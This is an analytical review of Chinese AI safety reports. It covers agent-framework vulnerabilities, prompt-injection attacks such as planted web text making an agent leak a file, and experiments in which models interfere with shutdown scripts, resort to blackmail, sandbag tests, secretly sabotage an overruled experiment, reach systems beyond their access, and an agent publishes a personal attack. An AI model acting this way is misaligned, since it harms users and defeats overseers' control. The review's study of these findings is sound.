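CAICT discusses this danger in two sentences of its 2026 safety report. It warns that flaws in agents can let attackers run their own code remotely. It adds that some frameworks, the toolkits developers use to build agents, trust requests from the same computer by default without checking who sent them, and that attackers can then exploit flaws in tool calls to get past the limits on their permissions. CAICT does not name the frameworks or cite a source.

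Suppose a developer is building an agent on her laptop. The framework starts a small service there so that she can test the agent. The service accepts any request from the laptop without a password, on the assumption that she sent it. But a malicious website can make her browser, which also runs on the laptop, send a request to the service. If one of the agent's tools has a flaw that lets a request run any program, the website's owner gains the developer's permissions on the laptop.

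360 and Tsinghua found this combination in PySpur, a framework for building agent workflows. They also found that the test service in Google's Agent Development Kit accepted connections from other machines and gave developers no setting to block them, although the documentation suggested that only local connections were necessary. CAICT's claim may come from their study, because the two describe the weakness in very similar terms.

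The team reported more than 20 flaws in open-source agent projects and lists 21 of them, in 17 projects. Eleven would let an attacker read or write files that should be out of reach. Two allow remote code execution, and two are mistakes in how a project sets permissions. Most of the 21 are the kind of programming error that web developers have dealt with for decades, and they have little to do with the model. They matter more in an agent framework because it often holds passwords for other services and has access to a lot of computing power.

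Nineteen of the flaws have numbers in the public CVE catalogue of software vulnerabilities, so other specialists can look them up. The list does not show how common such flaws are, because the team does not say how many projects it examined. 360 sells security products and found the flaws with its own AI agent, so it has a reason to advertise the results. Still, the study is much better evidence for CAICT's claim than anything in CAICT's own report.

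Some developers isolated their agents but then weakened the protection with a single setting. OpenManus, a general-purpose agent, moved its file operations into a sandbox, an environment isolated from the rest of the computer, but ran commands there with the highest privileges, which makes it easier for an attacker to break out. OpenHands, an agent that writes software, used two separate containers but gave one of them control over the whole container system, through which it could affect the computer itself.

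### Ollama's open port

Ollama, a program for running models locally, is the only software CAICT names in this part of the safety report. It left a port (a numbered entrance through which other programs can connect) open without a login. CAICT, relying on a notice from China's national cybersecurity notification centre, says outsiders could use this port to obtain sensitive material, feed in false information or disable the service.

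The case complicates CAICT's advice, in the same report, that organisations in finance, healthcare and education give priority to running models locally. CAICT says most banks already do this with outside technology to protect their data. A hospital might choose a local model to keep patient records off another company's servers. But if it connected those records to a service with an open port and no login, the records could be less protected than before.

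How serious the problem was depends partly on whether other machines could reach the open port. They could do so only if the program accepted connections from outside its own computer and no firewall blocked them. CAICT discusses neither condition and does not say how many installations outsiders could reach.

Ollama runs a model and returns its answers, but it is not an agent. An intruder who reaches it through an open port can steal computing time or interfere with the model, but cannot use Ollama alone to send the owner's emails. If the same port led to an agent, the intruder could use every tool the agent has.

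### Agents on phones

A phone's operating system normally keeps apps separate, so a game cannot read messages from the user's bank. An agent that works across apps has to cross these boundaries. In the blue book, CAICT describes two ways to do this. An app can offer an interface that lets the agent request a particular function, such as booking a taxi. Or the agent can read the screen, find the buttons and text boxes, and tap and type as a person would. CAICT considers screen reading harder because the model needs good visual understanding and a lot of computing power.

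The choice also affects security. Through an interface, a taxi app can give the agent only a price and an arrival time. An agent that reads the screen may see whatever the user sees, including a friend's message or a bank's one-time code that pops up during the booking.

The user may have let the assistant read the screen for another purpose. Some Xiaomi and OPPO phones, for example, let people ask the assistant about whatever is on the screen. Someone might turn this on to translate a menu, and unless the phone limits the permission to that task, the assistant could still read the screen when they open their banking app.

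CAICT wants consent for screen and voice data to depend on the situation, and devices to mask private details before the agent uses the data. It also warns that an attacker who gains control of AI built deep into the operating system could make it act beyond its authority. But the blue book describes no such incident, and the phone tests it reports score call handling, image editing and question answering. They do not show whether an assistant stays within its permissions.

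### Agents in government offices

In an office, the danger comes more from the number of systems an agent can reach. CAICT and Peking University expect government agents to work with approval, archive and payment systems, often across departments. Even if each connection is reasonable, together they can give the agent, and anyone who misleads it, access to more information about citizens than any single official has. Government agents may also keep a long-term memory of what each person has asked and applied for. CAICT and Peking University expect attackers to target these agents because so much sensitive data is in one place.

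CAICT's researchers list tool calls that exceed the agent's authority among the risks, and say that permission management doesn't keep up with changes. An official who moves from the housing department to the tax office should lose access to housing files. If nobody updates her agent's permissions, she may still be able to get the files by asking it.

Many Chinese government offices physically separate their internal networks from the internet. An agent that serves the public online therefore cannot look up household registration or property records, so an official has to step in. CAICT and Peking University accept that the separation is important for national security, but they discuss it mainly as an obstacle to automation. It is also one of the strongest protections in their report, because an attacker who takes over the public agent cannot use it to reach the records. A city that connected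 the networks to save officials time would lose that protection.

### The interests of the apps

In the safety report, CAICT asks companies to assess whether a new agent protects the legitimate rights and interests of both its user and the apps it operates. The assessment should cover how the agent collects and processes data, how it uses system permissions and how transparent its decisions are. CAICT does not explain what an app's interests are, or what should happen when they conflict with the user's.

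In the blue book, CAICT expects people to state a goal and leave the agent to choose and operate the apps, so agent platforms would attract more of the traffic. Developers would supply single functions and earn a share of the revenue based on how often agents call them. A company whose shopping app makes money from what people notice while browsing has an obvious reason to object to this, but it may also have better reasons. An agent that taps through thousands of pages can look like the automated accounts that shops block as fraudulent, and the company may be unable to tell whether the customer or the agent agreed to a purchase.

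A user who asks an agent for the cheapest hotel wants it to compare rival apps, but an app may refuse it access to protect customers' data, or only to protect its own profits. An app can decide what an agent may do through an interface, but has much less control over an agent that reads the screen. CAICT is leading work with device makers and app companies on a standard interface for phones, which would give apps more control.

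The companies thanked in the two reports have different stakes in this. The safety report thanks Tencent and Alibaba, which own many of the apps that agents would operate. Those named in the blue book mostly make phones, computers or chips. The acknowledgements don't prove that any company influenced the text, but a rule about apps' interests will move money between these groups, so CAICT should say more precisely which interests it means.

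### How easily can strangers mislead an agent?

An agent that reads screens, web pages and emails is exposed to whatever strangers have written there. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes the results of the largest public test of this risk in 2025, which ran from 8 March to 6 April. Gray Swan AI, a security company, offered $171,800 in prizes to people who could make agents break their own rules. The sponsors included the UK AI Security Institute, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

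Almost 2,000 participants attacked agents built on 22 models in 44 invented settings, such as a medical assistant with access to patients' records. The tools were simulated, so nobody lost real data or money. Participants made about 1.8 million attempts, and more than 62,000 succeeded. Every model repeatedly broke its rules. An AI system judged the attempts first, and human experts could review disputed cases.

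The organisers counted direct and indirect prompt injection separately. The table gives the share of sessions in which the attack succeeded.

| Aim of the attack | Direct | Indirect |
|---|---|---|
| Make the agent leak private information | 7.8% | 29.8% |
| Make it adopt a harmful goal | 7.0% | – |
| Make it produce forbidden content | 4.8% | 15.9% |
| Make it take a forbidden action | 4.2% | 36.8% |
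| All | 5.7% | 27.1% |

Forbidden actions were the hardest thing to get from the agents by asking directly, but the easiest to get by planting instructions in text they read. The agents were fairly good at refusing improper requests from users, but much worse at noticing when an instruction in a document had not come from the user. Missing planted instructions is the more worrying weakness for a company that lets an agent read its incoming mail.

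These rates do not predict how often an attack will succeed in practice, because the participants were skilled, were competing for prize money and could keep trying. None of the eight companies whose models were tested is Chinese, and the models date from early 2025, so the exact figures may not apply to the products that CAICT's readers use now. But 360 and Tsinghua got a similar result with working software. They planted text in a web page to take over Browser Use, a tool that lets an agent operate a browser, and made it send them a sensitive file from the user's computer.

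The competition also showed that more capable models were not reliably safer. GPT-4.5 was far larger than GPT-4o and did better on tests of ability, but it was not correspondingly harder to attack. When the organisers tried 4,700 of the best attacks on 19 models, most models broke nearly all the rules being tested within 10 to 100 attempts. Attacks that worked on the more resistant models often worked on the less resistant ones too. These results support CAICT's interest in limiting what an agent may do, because a company cannot count on its next model to resist bad instructions.

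### OpenClaw

OpenClaw, an open-source agent, soon tested CAICT's warnings outside the laboratory. It appeared in November 2025 as Clawdbot and was later called Moltbot. It runs on a personal computer, where it can read and write files, manage a calendar and take instructions through chat apps, according to *OpenClaw* (2026) by ThaiCERT, Thailand's computer emergency team. Chinese users nicknamed it the lobster, after its logo, and China's big cloud platforms offered one-click installation.

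On 5 February, soon after the safety report came out, CAICT's parent ministry warned that some people were running OpenClaw with inadequate security settings, according to StratNews Global's *China Flags OpenClaw's Security Risks*. On 10 March, China's national computer emergency response team, CNCERT, issued an alert that criticised the default settings and warned that hidden instructions in web pages could make the agent leak information. English accounts differ on how harshly the alert described the defaults. China Daily (2026) quotes it as calling them "extremely fragile", while TechNode (2026) has "relatively weak".

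Notices from Chinese universities are more specific about OpenClaw's defaults. Shanghai Jian Qiao University's *关于OpenClaw智能体软件的安全使用提示* (a notice on using OpenClaw safely) explains that older versions accepted connections from any network, not just from the computer they ran on. The University of Chinese Academy of Sciences' *关于OpenClaw等开源AI智能体网络安全风险排查* (a security checklist) adds that OpenClaw did not require a login by default and stored the keys to other AI services in plain text. Ollama had the same problem with exposed ports, but OpenClaw's ports give access to an agent.

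The local-trust problem also seems to have returned. *OpenClaw Critical Vulnerabilities* (2026), an advisory from the Western Australian government's security operations centre (WASOC), warns that malicious websites could take over a developer's agent without the developer doing anything. The flaw affected OpenClaw versions before 2026.1.29.

CAICT therefore identified the right weaknesses, at least among the technical ones. It deserves less credit for foresight, because 360 and Tsinghua had already found the same faults in other projects, and because a company would have learned little about what to check from two sentences that named no framework.

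How much harm the weaknesses caused is less clear. Xiamen University Tan Kah Kee College's *OpenClaw安全性风险全链路分析及提示*, another university notice, cites a February count of more than 135,000 copies visible from the internet, and at least 110 published flaws. Shanghai Jian Qiao University reports more than 340,000 visible copies. The counts may use different methods, and a visible copy has not necessarily been broken into. The Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026) reports that improper installation and use had already caused serious security concerns but does not say what happened. WASOC had no reports of attacks through the flaw on its own government's networks.

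OpenClaw also brought dangers that CAICT's report hardly covers. Shanghai Jian Qiao University warns of malicious plugins, which can steal keys or install a back door, and of strangers who charge to set up OpenClaw on other people's computers and may tamper with the machines. CAICT discusses the risks of open-source software, but it writes for companies, which have staff to vet what they install, while many of OpenClaw's users were individuals. *Guidelines released to curb OpenClaw security risks* (Cui, 2026) reports that CNCERT and an industry association published guidelines on 22 March with advice for individuals as well as for companies, cloud providers and developers.

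The larger gap in CAICT's account is how an attacker gets wide permissions. In the safety report, the attacker gets them by exploiting a flaw in a tool call, but OpenClaw's users often gave the agent wide permissions from the start. The agent needs access to every file on the computer, passwords and browser history to perform all its promised functions, according to Xiamen University Tan Kah Kee College. An attacker who misleads such an agent faces few remaining limits, and the agent can also delete important emails simply because it has misunderstood an instruction. China reportedly responded by barring government bodies, state-owned companies and major banks from installing OpenClaw on office devices, according to Indonesia's Universitas Gadjah Mada (2026).

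## How do the reports explain unpredictable and deceptive behaviour?

In its 2026 safety report, CAICT attributes unpredictable behaviour to emergence, the appearance of abilities in large models that smaller ones lack. It argues that nobody can predict which abilities will appear, so developers may lose control of what a model does. It then cites experiments in which American models resisted shutdown or resorted to blackmail, and a study of models that gave safer answers when they recognised a test. The experiments are real, but CAICT leaves out conditions that affect how to interpret them, and most have little to do with emergence.

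### The argument from emergence

CAICT says that models with ten billion or even a hundred billion parameters show abilities never seen in small models, such as complex reasoning, applying knowledge from one field to another, and holding a more coherent conversation. Researchers do not fully understand why these abilities emerge, so they cannot predict from theory which will come next, and developers cannot use training to set precise limits on them. CAICT concludes that this emergence can easily make a model's behaviour uncontrollable.

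The report cites no source for these claims and does not mention that researchers disagree about whether emergence is real. In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues, mostly at Google, described abilities that were absent in small models and appeared abruptly in larger ones. A year later, Rylan Schaeffer and two colleagues at Stanford University argued that many of these jumps come from how testers score the answers.

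Suppose a sum has a ten-digit answer, and the tester gives credit only if every digit is right. If errors are independent, a model that gets each digit right half the time will get the whole answer right about once in a thousand attempts. At 80% per digit it succeeds 11% of the time, and at 95% it succeeds 60% of the time. As the model steadily improves, its score stays near zero for a long time and then rises sharply. A tester who scored each digit separately would have noticed the improvement earlier.

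This weakens CAICT's claim that nobody can predict new abilities, but it weakens the practical concern less. Some tasks, such as a bank transfer, fail if a single digit is wrong, so an agent can still go from useless to useful, or from harmless to dangerous, over a narrow range of model sizes. A company that had tested only for complete success would be surprised by the change.

CAICT's explanation is better supported when it concerns training. IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'* describes an experiment that Anthropic published in November 2025. A model trained on real coding tasks began to hide its intentions and sabotage safety tools, although nobody had trained or told it to. In its title, Anthropic attributes this to reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score by exploiting flaws in its tasks. The bad behaviour came from what the model had practised and did not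 require an increase in its size.

Training can also restore limits on what a model will do. Early versions of Claude Opus 4 readily followed instructions to plan terrorist attacks, according to the system card, a safety document that Anthropic published with the model in May 2025. The company largely corrected this through several rounds of further work, which included adding back a training dataset it had accidentally left out. A developer may have to test a model to find out what such changes achieved.

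The weakest part of the argument is the step from unpredictable abilities to uncontrollable behaviour. A model can unexpectedly learn to translate Uzbek and still be under control, and it needs no new ability to write a threatening email. CAICT presents the experiments as further examples of what frontier models have done, but does not explain how emergence would have caused that behaviour.

### The shutdown tests

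Palisade Research, an American group that studies dangerous behaviour in AI, gave models a series of simple maths problems. After the third, models were warned that the computer would shut down as soon as they asked for another, according to Techzine's *OpenAI AI models ignore shutdown commands*. Their instructions asked them to allow the shutdown. Live Science's *OpenAI's 'smartest' AI model was explicitly told to shut down* reports that some OpenAI models interfered with the shutdown script anyway and finished the problems.

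Palisade ran the test 100 times with each model. CryptoSlate's *OpenAI’s o3 model defied shutdown commands in autonomy test* covers another version, which Palisade ran without the request to allow shutdown. The table gives the number of runs in which a model interfered.

| Model | Asked to allow shutdown | Not asked |
|---|---|---|
| Codex-mini (OpenAI) | 12 | More often |
| o3 (OpenAI) | 7 | More often |
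| o4-mini (OpenAI) | 1 | More often |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 0 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 0 | 9 |

CAICT gives the right figure for o3 and mentions the request, which makes the result more striking. But it also says that the three OpenAI models showed a marked tendency to refuse shutdown and got round it in a large number of tests. They got round it in 20 of 300 runs, and o4-mini did so in only one of its 100, which is hardly a marked tendency. CAICT also omits the version without the request, in which models from Anthropic and Google interfered with shutdown too, so readers could easily think the problem is limited to OpenAI.

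The counts are not enough to explain why the models interfered. Shutdown would have stopped them from finishing the maths, so a model that had learned to complete its task no matter what would behave the same way as one trying to preserve itself. A company would want to know which kind it had, because the first might accept shutdown once the work was done. In either case, the models could interfere only because they had access to the script that was supposed to shut them down.

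### The blackmail scenario

CAICT says that Claude Opus 4 used blackmail up to 84% of the time to make testers cancel its shutdown. CAICT cites a trade magazine, although the details are in Anthropic's system card. In the test, Claude worked as an assistant at an invented company. It could read emails implying that the company would soon replace it and that the engineer in charge of replacing it was having an affair. The testers instructed it to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals.

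Anthropic designed the scenario so that Claude could only blackmail the engineer or accept being replaced. When Claude had other options, it strongly preferred ethical ones, such as emailing pleas to the decision-makers. CAICT mentions neither fact, so the 84% figure looks like the rate at which the model resorts to blackmail whenever someone tries to switch it off.

CAICT understates the result in one respect. Claude chose blackmail in 84% of runs even when the emails described its replacement as more capable and as sharing its values, and it did so more often when they implied that the replacement had different values. Earlier Claude models also chose blackmail in a noticeable share of runs, though less often.

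CAICT calls this behaviour "strategic deception", but the term does not fit very well, because blackmail is a threat and Anthropic found that Claude nearly always described such actions openly. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found better evidence of deception. It tested an early version of the model, found more strategic deception than in any other model it had studied, and advised against deploying that version, even inside Anthropic. Anthropic largely attributes Apollo's results to the early version's excessive obedience to harmful instructions.

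The difference between versions also matters for another CAICT claim, made without a footnote, that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 tended to conceal their aims in some extreme scenarios and even tried to escape evaluation. Apollo did find that the early Opus 4 could deliberately do badly on a test when a good result would lead to the model being withdrawn. But Anthropic saw no significant sign of deliberate underperformance in any version it tested, and little evidence of systematic deception. It concluded that its findings did not amount to a major new risk. Anthropic has an obvious interest in reaching that conclusion about its own product, but CAICT should have reported it alongside the 84%.

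### Models that recognise a test

The last experiment CAICT cites comes from Fudan University in Shanghai. CAICT says that models with strong reasoning and memory deliberately behave more safely in tests and revert in real settings. *Evaluation Faking* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared 17 models with between 0.5 billion and 671 billion parameters. The researchers sent each model the same 313 forbidden requests under several conditions, including one where the prompt did not mention a test and one where it explained the evaluation in full. Software then checked how often each model's written reasoning mentioned a test and how often its answers were safe.

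| Model | Mentioned a test: not told | Told | Safe answers: not told | Told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3% | 94% | 55% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 6% | 80% | 1% | 34% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 9% | 59% | 72% | 100% |
| Mistral Large | 0% | 74% | 3% | 78% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0% | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Most of the larger models gave clearly safer answers when they knew about the test. CAICT says that researchers saw this particularly in agents with memory and in reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. On average, reasoning models recognised tests more often than comparable models, by 16 percentage points. But DeepSeek-V3 and Mistral Large, which are not reasoning models, also changed their behaviour a great deal. A model can evidently also recognise a test without behaving any better. When DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, had a memory of earlier test questions,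 it mentioned a test in 92% of cases but gave safe answers in only 7%.

The claim about real settings goes beyond the evidence, because no real users took part. The model was answering test questions even when the prompt did not mention a test. In the condition closest to ordinary use, the prompt falsely implied that nobody was evaluating the model. Fan and colleagues report that safe answers became less common in this condition but stayed above the baseline. A model could plausibly be less careful with real users, but testing this would require comparing its behaviour in tests with its behaviour in use.

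Fan and colleagues also avoid saying that the models act deliberately. They point out that training text is full of students guessing what examiners want and job candidates adjusting to interviewers, so a model may simply have learned the pattern. The scores are unreliable either way, so CAICT did not need to attribute intention to the models.

Of CAICT's three experiments, only the one on test recognition bears directly on emergence. Small models rarely recognised that they were being tested, but recognition rose steeply in large ones. Size does not fully explain the difference, because Llama and Qwen are almost the same size, yet one mentioned the test in 1% of cases and the other in 59%. The scoring may also exaggerate the increase, because a model had to state explicitly that it recognised the test, and a weaker suspicion would not have counted.

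CAICT names OpenAI and Anthropic when it describes the other experiments, but it names neither the models nor their makers when it describes the Fudan results. Most of the models were Chinese, from Alibaba and DeepSeek, and anyone can download them. A Chinese company reading about blackmail might reasonably see it as a fault in another company's product. The Fudan results should be harder to dismiss, because the company may be running one of these models and relying on its safety scores. CAICT does recommend that developers test for hidden behaviour.

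### Are the experiments too contrived?

Critics object that such scenarios reveal little about normal use. Digital Watch's *Safety experiments spark debate over Anthropic’s Claude AI model* stresses that Claude made threats only in experiments designed to probe its worst behaviour. Fortune (2025) calls the blackmail test "highly contrived", but accepts that it shows Claude is capable of unethical strategic reasoning when it has survival-like objectives and no ethical options. Anthropic says Claude does not seem to tend towards this behaviour in ordinary contexts.

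The objection is right about frequency. If the designer closes off every other option, the 84% figure reflects the scenario as much as the model, and nobody should use it to estimate how often an office assistant will threaten staff. But a contrived test can still expose a fault, just as driving a car into a wall can. Only evidence from real use or accidents can show how often the fault will matter. CAICT had little such evidence to cite in January 2026, though much more appeared over the following months.

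### What happened in 2026

Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* reports Anthropic's statement that newer models no longer attempt blackmail. The company believes the behaviour came from internet text that portrays AI as evil and bent on self-preservation. Similarly, in 2025 an early version of Claude Opus 4 sometimes adopted the persona of a deceptive AI, probably because its training data included transcripts from Anthropic's own published research on deception. If Anthropic is right, the blackmail fits CAICT's warnings about training data better than its argument about emergence.

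Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, found new problems by testing models in invented workplaces. In one, managers had overruled an agent's objection to an AI experiment. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly interfered with the experiment in 11 of 20 runs, and in another eight it interfered but told the team. Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, interfered secretly once and openly ten times, and DeepSeek V4 interfered openly eight times. The other nine models all interfered openly in some runs but never secretly. Chinese models therefore share at least part of the problem.

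Lynch and colleagues warn against ranking models by these figures, because they searched for failures and tailored the scenario to some of the models. They also recorded when a model mentioned that it might be in a test. Gemini mentioned this in 12 of its 20 runs and secretly interfered in seven of those, compared with four of the other eight. Mentioning a test made no clear difference, although 20 runs are too few to be sure. By contrast, models in the Fudan study usually gave safer answers when they recognised a test.

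Events outside the laboratory bear more directly on the critics' objection. Lynch and colleagues recount how an OpenClaw agent submitted code to a public software project. When a volunteer rejected it, the agent published a personal attack to pressure him to change his mind. Nobody had staged the situation or closed off the agent's other options. One incident does not show how common such behaviour is, but coercion by an agent is no longer purely hypothetical.

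CAICT worries about models that behave well because they recognise a test. More serious incidents occurred when models were wrongly told that they were in a test, which CAICT did not anticipate. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during security exercises. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left them online. Fortune (2026) reports that in one case, harmful software published by Claude reached 15 real systems. In another, the model stopped on its own after concluding that the system it had entered was not part of the exercise.

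The cases are a poor guide to ordinary use, since Anthropic had given the models false information and, as is usual in such exercises, had switched off their cyber safeguards. They also seem rare. Anthropic searched about 481 million records of model activity and found no other incident as severe. But none of the affected organisations had noticed the intrusion before Anthropic told them, so outsiders might never have learned of it.

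Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, describes milder but less artificial behaviour, seen in both tests and everyday work at the company. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, reached data behind an access restriction or a fee, and got around limits on its own web tool. Some of the websites belonged to American government agencies. Prokerala's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a local police department a tip about a homicide, claiming to recall seeing someone who matched a description.

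Anthropic says that the known cases had minimal impact and were much less severe than the intrusions. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company has nevertheless cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. Anthropic has not named the organisations, so outsiders cannot easily check its view of the harm.

The four kinds of action look like an agent continuing a task after it should have stopped, and none looks like an attempt to avoid shutdown. In a 2026 risk report on another model, Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic says it has seen the model take improper actions to complete difficult tasks but does not believe the model has dangerous goals of its own. Palisade's shutdown results fit the same explanation.

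CAICT was therefore right that capable models can behave in ways their developers neither intend nor promptly notice. Its explanation, which relies on emergence, has held up less well, because an agent needs persistence and access to exploit a basic flaw or fill in a form, not a mysterious new ability. A company can restrict an agent's access without first working out what emergence is.

### Present and frontier risks

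In the safety chapter of its industry report, CAICT groups the same evidence differently, into "present" risks, which it links to the wider use of AI, and "frontier" risks, which it links to AI's growing ability. The present risks are attacks on models' reasoning, hallucination and attacks on agents. CAICT's examples are a Duke University experiment in which an attack cut models' refusal rate for harmful requests to 4%, a $5,000 fine for American lawyers who relied on invented cases, and the leak of internal instructions from the agent Manus.

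The frontier risks are self-replication, resistance to shutdown, and deception with coercion. On self-replication, CAICT reports that a Fudan team tested 32 Chinese and foreign models and found that 11 could copy themselves. It names Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen, so it does not treat frontier risk as a purely American problem. But it cites a news article for the result and does not describe the test conditions, which matter as much here as they did for blackmail. Copying files on a computer the testers control is much easier than spreading to other computers and continuing to run there.

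The division between the two kinds of risk is not clear-cut. The Duke result comes from a laboratory experiment, like those on the frontier list, and an agent that won't stop can cause harm even if its model is not especially advanced. CAICT describes the two kinds of risk as intertwined in the chapter's heading but does not explain how. They would overlap, for example, if an AI travel agent ignored a spending limit to finish a booking. The persistence would belong on CAICT's frontier list, while the lost money would be an ordinary consumer complaint.

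The chapter's practical measures mostly address present risks. They include content tests, cleaner data, access controls and watermarks. For frontier risks, CAICT mainly points to Anthropic's risk thresholds and to a statement signed by scientists in Shanghai that calls for international red lines.

### AI that may surpass people

At the end of the safety report, CAICT returns to the self-adapting systems it expects in the distant future. It says they may exceed human intelligence and even become self-aware. It considers it highly uncertain whether they would act in line with humanity's core interests. People would then have to redraw ethical boundaries and rebuild social rules. CAICT calls for research into systems that are safe by design, for flexible governance that involves companies and the public, and for closer international cooperation.

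Self-awareness adds little to the argument, because an agent that pursues the wrong objective very competently would be dangerous whether or not it was conscious. None of the cited experiments measures self-awareness, and Fan and colleagues deliberately avoid the word "awareness".

The timing is also unclear, because CAICT gives no dates. Thirty pages earlier, it says that research on superintelligence is already moving from theory into early practice, and cites a statement that scientists launched in October 2025. CAICT says the statement warns of enormous potential risks, but the statement also called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and there is strong public support. CAICT does not mention the proposed ban, and its own remedies all assume that development will continue.

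The industry report's outlook is shorter and more concrete. CAICT accepts that AI safety poses unsolved theoretical problems as well as engineering ones, and concludes that the aim should be to operate safely while risks remain. It calls for tests of a model's internal workings and a physical last line of defence against loss of control. CAICT doesn't specify what this defence would be, but it presumably means measures such as cutting power or network connections, which people can do without the model's cooperation.

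## What do the reports say about risks among many agents?

CAICT's work on groups of agents is mainly about trust between them. Before one company's agent buys something from another's, it should check who runs the other agent and what each of them may do. Such checks are central to Terminal Agent Security 2025, the joint report on device agents, and to Agent Security Link (ASL), a protocol that CAICT helped develop. They help against impostors and altered messages but do little about genuine agents that duplicate each other's work, keep prices high together or copy each other's faults.

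### How protocols connect agents

In its industry report, CAICT treats the connection of agents mainly as progress and praises MCP for making outside tools and data "plug and play". Without a common standard, developers have to build 100 separate connections for five agents to reach the same 20 tools. With a common standard, they build one for each agent and one for each tool, or 25 in total.

A2A, or Agent2Agent, is a Google protocol that links agents to one another. Each agent has an Agent Card, a description of its abilities that software can read. An assistant that needs a translation can search the cards and pick a suitable agent, even if another company built that agent with different tools. But the card alone doesn't prove that the agent translates well, or that the company named on it runs the agent.

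CAICT also lists three Chinese protocols: ANP, from an open-source community of the same name; ACP, from AgentUnion; and Haichuan Technology's RVP, which aims to join the virtual and physical worlds. CAICT credits them with supporting cooperation among agents in China, but it doesn't compare them or say how widely companies use them. It expects common protocols to end the practice of building a separate interface for every system. That will happen only if companies settle on a few protocols or build reliable bridges between them, because an agent that supports only ANP cannot communicate directly with one that supports only A2A.

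CAICT gives an example of this cooperation from coal mining, where the China Coal Research Institute has developed a dispatch platform in which several agents make decisions together. CAICT describes a shift from helping human dispatchers to deciding autonomously, and from dispatching with few people to "lights-out" dispatching. If these agents misunderstood one another, they could conceivably send a vehicle into a tunnel where people were working. However, the safety chapter of the same report lists no risks that come from agents working together.

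### Three lines of protection

Terminal Agent Security 2025, by CAICT, Shanghai AI Lab, Ant Group and the IIFAA, gives the subject much more attention. AntTech describes it as the first systematic review of how to classify, detect and reduce the risks of agents. In *Open source safety initiatives unveiled as AI agents enter everyday business*, City News Service more narrowly calls it the first report in China to focus on safety protocols for agents in consumer and business systems, and translates the title with "Safety" instead of "Security".

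CAICT and Ant Group helped found the IIFAA in 2015, along with Alibaba, Huawei, ZTE and Ping An Technology, and the alliance now has more than 300 members. Because the partners are closely connected, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among four independent groups would be.

According to AntTech, the partners argue that the risks grow as models understand users better and do more for them. Besides data leaks, the risks now include attackers manipulating a model's behaviour, forging an agent's identity or deceiving its sensors. The partners divide the defences into three lines.

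| Line of protection | Measures | A problem it could prevent |
|---|---|---|
| The single agent | Guardrails, removal of harmful training data, alignment of the underlying model, flexible management | A phone assistant follows a harmful request |
| Connections between agents | Authentication, trusted flows of data and services, trusted sharing of memory | A stranger's agent poses as a car park's payment agent |
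| The device | Private sandboxes, trusted connections between devices | Another app reads what a pair of glasses has recorded |

Chang Yongbo, AI director of CAICT's East China division, compared agents to the next generation of operating systems. The comparison helps explain why the device needs its own protection. An operating system decides which programs may use the camera or open a file, so a fault in it can affect everything on the device. If an agent takes over some of those decisions, a fault in the agent can also affect the whole device.

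The three lines also depend on one another. An agent that has obeyed an instruction hidden in a web page keeps its genuine credentials, so it passes another agent's identity check. The second agent then receives a harmful request from an agent it has good reason to trust.

This makes the first line especially important, but its strength is hard to judge. AntTech's *How Can We Build Trustworthy AI with Systemic Multi‑Agent Governance?* covers a talk in Geneva by Yang Xiaofang, Ant Group's director of model data security. Yang said the industry has no unified standard for testing the security of a single agent from end to end, which makes the risks hard to quantify. A company that connects two such agents takes on the risks of each, which it cannot measure well, plus any that arise between them.

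Some of the defences are already commercial products. *2025国家网络安全周在昆明开幕,蚂蚁集团gPass等多款安全可信AI技术亮相* (勃潺, 2025) describes gPass, Ant Group's system for connecting smart glasses to agents. gPass encrypts data, authenticates the device and recognises the wearer by voice, iris or fingerprint. It can also pass messages among several agents according to the time and the wearer's needs. By September 2025, it supported payments on glasses from Rokid, Xiaomi and others. Ant Group sells the kind of protection that the joint report recommends, so companies have reason to compare other products before choosing Ant's.

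### Four checks in one purchase

The IIFAA launched ASL in April 2025 to make cooperation among agents secure. CAICT's terminal laboratory, the IIFAA and more than twenty companies have since published it as a formal protocol. It works alongside MCP and A2A.

In its announcement, CAICT names three weaknesses in how agents now work together. Agents have trouble verifying their partners, and attackers can forge connections or alter data. A user's intent can change as it passes from one organisation's agent to another's. When agents delegate work through several levels, the limits of what each may do are hard to state, check or trace. ASL addresses these problems with checks of connection, identity, intent and authorisation.

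Suppose Chen asks the assistant on her phone to buy a rice cooker for no more than 300 yuan, with delivery by Friday. The phone maker's assistant contacts a shop's sales agent, which asks a courier's agent to arrange delivery.

| Check | What the agents establish | What could happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Connection | Messages arrive unaltered and in order, and nobody can reuse an old one | An attacker sends the order again, and Chen pays for two cookers |
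| Identity | The sales agent belongs to the shop and runs in an environment that nobody has tampered with | A fraudster's agent takes the money |
| Intent | Chen's original request stays the same all the way | "No more than 300 yuan" turns into "about 300 yuan" |
| Authorisation | The shop may charge Chen up to 300 yuan, while the courier gets only her address | The courier's agent charges her account |

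AntTech's *How Ant Group’s ASL Protocol Bridges the Trust Gap in Multi‑Agent Collaboration* explains that the two agents first authenticate each other. The shop therefore learns whose agent is calling, whereas an ordinary shopping site only proves its own identity to the customer's browser. ASL checks each agent's credential together with the state of the system the agent runs on, so a thief who copied the credential to another computer should fail the check. This depends on how reliably the system can report its own state.

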